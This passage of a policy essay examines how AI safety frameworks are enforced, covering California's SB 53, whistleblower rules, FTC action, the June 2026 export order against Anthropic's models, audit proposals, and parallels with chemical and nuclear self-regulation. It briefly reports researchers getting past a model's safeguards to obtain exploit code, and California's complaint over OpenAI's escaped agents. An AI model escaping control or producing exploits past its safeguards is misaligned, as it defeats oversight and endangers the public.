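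Anthropic's compliance document and voluntary policy seem to follow a similar pattern. Anthropic says the compliance document covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has a capability threshold in version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the compliance document much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

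In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex. It relied on a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about safeguards for models used inside the company. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published nearly four months later, has no equivalent rule. If the same thing happened today, OpenAI could argue that it had broken no commitment the law required it to keep.

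California could argue that the Preparedness Framework meets SB 53's definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, whatever OpenAI calls it. In support, it could cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and the company's referral of readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. California could make a similar argument about Anthropic, which writes that it meets the requirements through documents "including" its compliance framework. However, the law refers to "a" framework that the developer publishes, and both companies have made clear which one they mean. No court has decided the question.

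The state's stronger response is its ban on false statements, which covers everything a developer tells people about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI said it had followed its Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, the attorney general could sue over that statement. A company could avoid such a suit by admitting the breach or not mentioning it. The law therefore does something to deter companies from lying about their voluntary policies, but little to stop them from openly abandoning those policies.

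The companies have good reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that differs from current rules. OpenAI wants to use its own definition of catastrophic risk and to cover models regardless of how much computing power went into them. A company that could be sued over every ambitious statement would probably make fewer of them. But readers may assume that the more ambitious voluntary document is legally binding. Anthropic encouraged a version of that assumption when it announced its compliance framework, writing that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the promise had been in the compliance document.

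### What employees can report

A regulator can't enforce a framework if it never learns of a breach. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report that a developer has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

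These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors from the bill, according to the Assembly committee. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. In Europe, a general whistleblowing directive applies.

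Outsiders will see little of what employees report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting by January 2027. Confidentiality makes it safer for employees to report, but it also means that one official decides whether to act on what they say.

### Deception, unfair practices and contracts

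American laws that aren't specific to AI already punish some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has done so against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2011 by accepting an order about how it handled users' data, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine a company for breaking an order.

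A safety framework is harder to enforce under deception law. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, few of whom have read a framework. Words like "sufficiently" make it difficult to prove that a claim was false. A company that honestly describes its plans and later changes them may not have deceived anyone. A plain statement such as "we test every model before release" would be much easier to enforce.

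CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, but an investigator who can compare internal records with public claims is already better informed than the watchdogs who had to rely on system cards.

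In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal, they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Under the state's main unfair-competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The case could also discourage candid warnings, because lawyers will advise executives to give fewer if the warnings become evidence against them.

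The state doesn't face the same obstacle. California filed its own complaint against OpenAI that month over the company's escaped agents and other conduct, seeking an injunction as well as civil penalties. SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its framework, so a court would have to rely on other law to order OpenAI to change how it works.

Contracts can make commitments enforceable without legislation. A bank buying access to a model could attach a particular version of the developer's framework to the contract, require notice of any weakening and keep the right to end the contract. The bank could then enforce the commitment in court, but it could also waive it in return for a discount, and the public would have no say. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are stronger in this respect because the attorneys general act for the public. A contract can even weaken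 a legal safety duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### The order that took Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government stopped the use of two Anthropic models within hours, without relying on any safety framework. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

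On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers in response. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

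The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has published neither contrary evidence nor the order itself.

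Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. The letter that ended the restrictions supports this explanation, because it lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's exports and "deemed" exports, meaning the release of technology to foreigners within the country (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

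On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (letter quoted in Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier pre-release access to powerful models.

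This is a much clearer case of constraint than any delay the companies chose for themselves. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Because the company resisted and then complied within hours of an order, outsiders don't have to guess what it would have done without one.

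Whether the order made anyone safer is much less clear. The order didn't depend on whether Anthropic had followed its policy, and there was no published standard Anthropic could meet to get its models back. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic complied but argued that the government should block models only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order had no public process like the one in SB 53, although SB 53 includes no power to stop a release.

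### Proposals and the gaps they would close

Most proposals for stronger law address a particular weakness in the present arrangements.

| Gap | Where it has mattered | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write their own standards | GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had a standard for it | Minimum standards written by others |
| Nobody has to check compliance | Outsiders learned of gaps in Anthropic's early tests only because it reported them | Independent audit |
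| The developer picks its reviewer | Anthropic could decline METR's next review | Licences, pooled funding and random assignment |
| Leaders can ignore advice in private | OpenAI's Expert Council and erotic chat | A duty to publish and answer advice |
| No fair process for stopping a release | The June 2026 order | An agency that can block models, subject to the courts |
| Rivals needn't wait | Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause | The same waiting period for every developer |

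Audit requirements are the most popular proposal, but they have been hard to pass. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, then removed the requirement before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois lawmakers kept one in SB 315, which they had approved by June 2026. Another New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would provide for a third party to verify that a developer complies with its framework. The developer would choose and hire the verifier, which could be anyone except an affiliate.

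Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the document is easy to comply with. Audits would be more useful for checking facts, such as whether staff ran the promised tests and ran them in a way that could reveal the model's abilities. To judge whether a company's standards are too low, an auditor would need outside standards to compare them with.

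Senator Gounardes introduced another New York bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to set minimum standards for what frameworks contain. Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the rules that companies must use and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. A proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would go further. The government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Competition might produce better methods than a single agency could, but it might also reward the regulators that ask least of their clients, as happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme would work only if the government were willing to withdraw licences from lenient regulators.

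In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic itself proposes a law that would fill several of these gaps. Developers would certify every year that they had followed their own safety frameworks, with fines that grow with global revenue. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. An agency could also seek fines, ban new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

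In one version of the proposal, the agency could use that last power only through a lawsuit and only in listed circumstances, for example if the required evaluation was missing or had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own view of the danger. Those limits would have prevented an order like the one in June unless an evaluator's finding supported it. They would also make the evaluator's judgement decisive, so a weak or captured evaluator could leave the agency unable to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic offers these as options and acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

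Amodei went further in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place evaluators inside laboratories, let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A waiting period is easy to check once regulators have decided which models it covers. Because it would apply to every American laboratory, a careful company would not fall behind domestic rivals by obeying, though the rule would not bind developers abroad. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect established firms. That suspicion is reasonable when a market leader proposes the rules, but Anthropic's June proposal applies only to developers with at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, so its main burden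 would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

Requiring developers to respond to advice would be less burdensome than any of these. SB 53 already requires a report with each new model, and California could require that report to include any written objection from a safety committee or advisory panel and the company's reply. A developer could still ignore the advice. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to advise, by January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. Better definitions could extend the law to a dangerous model that used less computing power, but they wouldn't make any framework more demanding.

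### The case against fixed standards and the federal push

According to Gallagher's summary, the AI policy writer Dean Ball thinks prescribing so little is arguably a strength of SB 53. In his view, the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The experience of OpenAI and Anthropic supports this. Each wrote precise tests in 2023 that it later found to be flawed, and a statute would have been harder to correct than a company policy. Computing thresholds could also fail, because a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model that falls below them.

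As with the companies' own frameworks, this argument is stronger against fixed technical tests than against procedures such as audits or advance notice of changes. New York's approach also partly addresses it, since a department that can issue rules can revise them without waiting for the legislature. But officials with broad discretion can use it abruptly or for the wrong reasons, as the June order illustrates.

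The state laws may be blocked before it is clear whether they constrain developers. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order to create a task force that would challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could block one, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

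The cost of complying with many different laws is still modest for frontier developers, although supporters of a single national law are right to raise it. California's and New York's laws are now so similar that one document can probably satisfy most of both, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover both California and Europe. CSIS argues that Congress should build on what the states have tried. Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal.

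If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, American developers would still answer to the FTC for deceiving consumers, to customers under their contracts, and to the European Commission for models they offer in Europe. But no American law would require them to have a safety framework or to follow one they already had.

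## Whether frameworks legitimise decisions already taken

SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework but lets the developer decide most of what that framework demands. Some critics think the companies' voluntary policies are one reason the law asks for so little. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders take a framework or an advisory panel as evidence that a company is restraining itself.
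2. The company would have made the same decisions without it.
3. Because the company looks restrained, people press less hard for binding rules.
4. The framework therefore leaves the public worse protected than if it had never existed.

The claim that frameworks discourage binding rules matters most. A framework that changed nothing would be harmless unless it discouraged legislation, and even one that made a company somewhat more careful could do harm overall if it prevented a strong law. Examples of constraint, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 filters, therefore weaken the argument but do not refute it.

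Siméon Campos, who later co-wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, made an early version of this argument in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. Campos wanted companies to rename responsible scaling policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state in each one that they had made it unilaterally, in the middle of a race. Campos accepted that the policies might improve safety, but did not want governments to adopt them as public policy.

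A critic of Anthropic, commenting on Holden Karnofsky's post about version 3.0, thinks the policies also drew effort away from lobbying. In 2023, people worried about AI disagreed over whether to ask governments to limit the computing power used in training, or to work on tests and company commitments first. The critic estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into tests and commitments. Someone from METR replied that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for limiting training runs. If he is right, lobbying for limits would probably have achieved little.

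### Whom the policies reassure

*Beware safety washing* compares AI companies' safety claims with meat labels that suggest humane farming. In a food marketing firm's survey, claims about animal welfare or natural production made more than half of consumers more inclined to buy. The comparison is only suggestive, because few people read a framework before choosing a chatbot.

The frameworks have evidently not won over the public. Few of the Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Specialists are sceptical too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and notes the lack of standardised external audits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the companies' commitments as "failing" on legitimacy because the companies define the risks and choose the tests without a democratic mandate.

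Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) failed xAI, even though it had a safety framework, along with DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

The policies may have had more effect on people close to the companies. Another commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few details of who had relied on what. If so, the policy may have reassured some of the people most likely to campaign for stricter rules.

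### Formal rules that don't guide the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it gain resources and survive. But the official rules often get in the way of the work. Managers can avoid this conflict by decoupling the rules from what employees do.

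Managers who decouple rules from work tend to set vague goals, leave practical matters to professionals, avoid data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies. Meyer and Rowan expected such decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can tell whether a school has educated its pupils. The chance that a model will cause a catastrophe is even harder to observe.

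Meyer and Rowan's account partly fits AI developers. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks is a vague goal, and xAI published a numerical limit on lying, then released a model that exceeded it a week later. But Meyer and Rowan also predicted that such organisations would try to minimise inspection, whereas Anthropic gave METR access to unredacted reports and let it publish harsh criticism of one of them.

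Decoupling isn't necessarily dishonest. Meyer and Rowan call the good faith it generates "in no way fraudulent", because committed employees often work behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A company might therefore write a framework to satisfy outsiders, then hire people who take it literally and use it in arguments with their colleagues.

### Policies that courts accept as proof

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers considerable room to decide how to comply. They set up antidiscrimination policies, complaints procedures and special offices. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that lawyers and eventually judges came to treat these arrangements as evidence of compliance, so the organisations the law was meant to control helped decide what it required. She thought this was most likely when the law is ambiguous,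 nobody has a clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries such as lawyers interpret the rules, all of which is true of AI safety law.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such policies that an employer had not discriminated. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) then examined who won discrimination cases.

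In a case from 2000, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's complaints procedure required her to report the harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still counted the procedure in the company's favour, because "any reasonable policy will do".

The odds that the employee would win anything were about two-thirds lower for each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny, and about 70% lower for each policy that a judge examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy was thus almost as useful to an employer as one that had passed scrutiny, and judges accepted nearly twice as many policies without scrutiny as they examined and approved.

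Krieger and colleagues can't tell whether the policies caused these rulings, since a judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited a policy afterwards. They doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also appeared in a type of ruling where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

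No court has yet decided how much weight a safety framework carries as evidence. After an AI disaster, a judge might ask only whether the developer had a framework and a safety committee, not whether either had worked. In discrimination cases, judges gradually came to accept employers' own idea of compliance. SB 53 gives companies more direct influence over the law, because California's legislators made each developer's own framework the standard it must meet.

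The employment research also gives some reason for optimism. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that employers promoted more women and minority managers when someone would hold them accountable for tangible goals, and that diversity training did little. By analogy, a framework with a checkable promise and an outside enforcer should constrain developers more than one that mainly creates committees.

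### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

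The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Each company set its own goals and assessed its own progress. In principle, a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

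King and Lenox compared firms inside and outside the programme, which had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, scored each plant by how far it departed from that estimate, and averaged the scores across each firm's plants.

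Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that check relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The study is good evidence that membership brought no detectable extra improvement, and weaker evidence that it made firms worse. Later research on plants' air pollution also found no benefit, and in some analyses members did 7–9% worse.

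The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, membership helped legitimise members while other firms faced more pressure to improve.

It is less clear whether Responsible Care weakened demand for regulation, which King and Lenox did not measure. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions the view that the programme began as a way to "head off an avalanche of regulation". Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, writes that trade associations introduced them in industries that the public and government distrusted. These accounts suggest that the industry had a motive to seek legitimacy, but not that it succeeded.

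The programme later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replied that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added security requirements that third parties would verify. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. A weak code can therefore give critics a standard to measure companies against, but King and Lenox could do this only because the law required companies to publish their emissions, and AI developers publish no equivalent figure.

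### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade every plant. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his 1994 book, because a serious accident at one plant could have closed all the plants.

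INPO can rely on more than embarrassment to influence plants. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The next year INPO condemned the company's leadership in writing, and the company's two top executives soon stepped down.

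Rees considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the reduction isn't all due to INPO.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI frameworks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company | The institute's inspectors | Mostly the developer, with some outside review |
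| Cost of falling short | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible closure | Bad publicity and, under some laws, fines |
| Competition among members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |
| What the public sees | Emissions reports required by law | No grades | Developers' own reports and some reviews |

AI developers have some of the nuclear industry's advantages. Only a few are at the frontier, and one company's accident can bring political trouble for all of them, as the Hugging Face incident did. But AI developers try to take each other's customers by releasing new models every few months, and nuclear companies did not compete this way. AI also has no insurer that grades developers and no American agency with a settled legal process for stopping a release.

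King later concluded that effective self-regulation depends on outside pressure, such as the threat of government action, and on impartial checks of compliance. Frameworks now have some of both but are still closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

### What employees report

Karnofsky gives the most detailed inside account of how a framework helped staff get safety work done. He says the policy helped Anthropic build its filters because everyone knew that its leaders had publicly backed the goal. Anyone who got in the way could expect friction and perhaps a complaint to senior management. Karnofsky thinks this shared understanding helped more than the threat of delaying a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer also took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with the departments involved. Staff had to gather evidence for a public report on the ASL-3 safeguards, and doing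 so showed them where their protections were weakest.

He has reasons to defend the company, since he works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he is frank about the policy's limits. He isn't sure the filters deserved all the effort they received, and he does not believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. If a company adopts one only to look good, he expects the policy to have "little to no effect" and the company to drop it once it becomes burdensome. Critics who think frameworks only legitimise decisions already taken would agree with much of this.

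In its official assessment, Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, but admits that the capability thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks.

Accounts from OpenAI employees suggest that the company had in effect decided to release GPT-4o before its safety tests were finished. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet a launch date in May. One employee said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

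An alarming test result could still have stopped GPT-4o. But staff had little time to investigate an unclear one, and anyone who asked for more time would have had to challenge a date the company had already set. The framework was then only five months old. OpenAI was much more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, though partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he may have had a motive to criticise OpenAI, but he did so publicly, and colleagues could have contradicted him.

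These accounts are consistent with Karnofsky's. At Anthropic, a senior official spent years making the policy part of other people's work. Employees can use a framework as an argument only if someone with authority will listen and there is still time to change the plan.

### How much of the argument holds

For the largest decisions, critics are probably right that companies would act much the same without a framework. Karnofsky expects no framework to cause a significant pause, and Anthropic removed its promise to pause before the promise could take effect. Companies have dropped other voluntary limits when commercial opportunities arose. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Critics are wrong about some smaller decisions, such as how well to filter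 requests for help with biological weapons.

Critics' usual claim that frameworks weaken demand for binding rules is doubtful. California, New York and the European Union all passed laws after companies began publishing frameworks. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development if necessary. They included 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, the two companies with the oldest frameworks, so working under a framework had not convinced these people that voluntary action was enough.

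Frameworks seem to have had more influence on what the laws contain. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, because they worry about slowing the industry. The frameworks gave them a template they knew was feasible, but it lacked firm limits on risk or any duty to stop. This is close to Edelman's account of employers and civil rights law, and to what Campos warned against.

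Whether the public lost out depends on what legislators would have done without the frameworks as a template. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic attributes slow federal action to a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, which would have hindered strong rules in any case. SB 53 may therefore have been the best law available, and the frameworks may have made it possible. But the public would have lost out if legislators had the votes for minimum standards or compulsory audits and settled for SB 53 instead.

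A framework can constrain a company and legitimise its decisions at the same time because it contains many promises, and people who see the company keep one may trust it to keep the rest. Anthropic succeeded with its weapons filters, but that was poor evidence that it would keep its far more expensive promise to protect advanced models from foreign governments.

Companies could reduce this effect and keep the useful promises by separating firm plans from hopes, as Anthropic now does. If Anthropic had done so in 2023, fewer people would have relied on its promise to pause, and it could still have built the filters.
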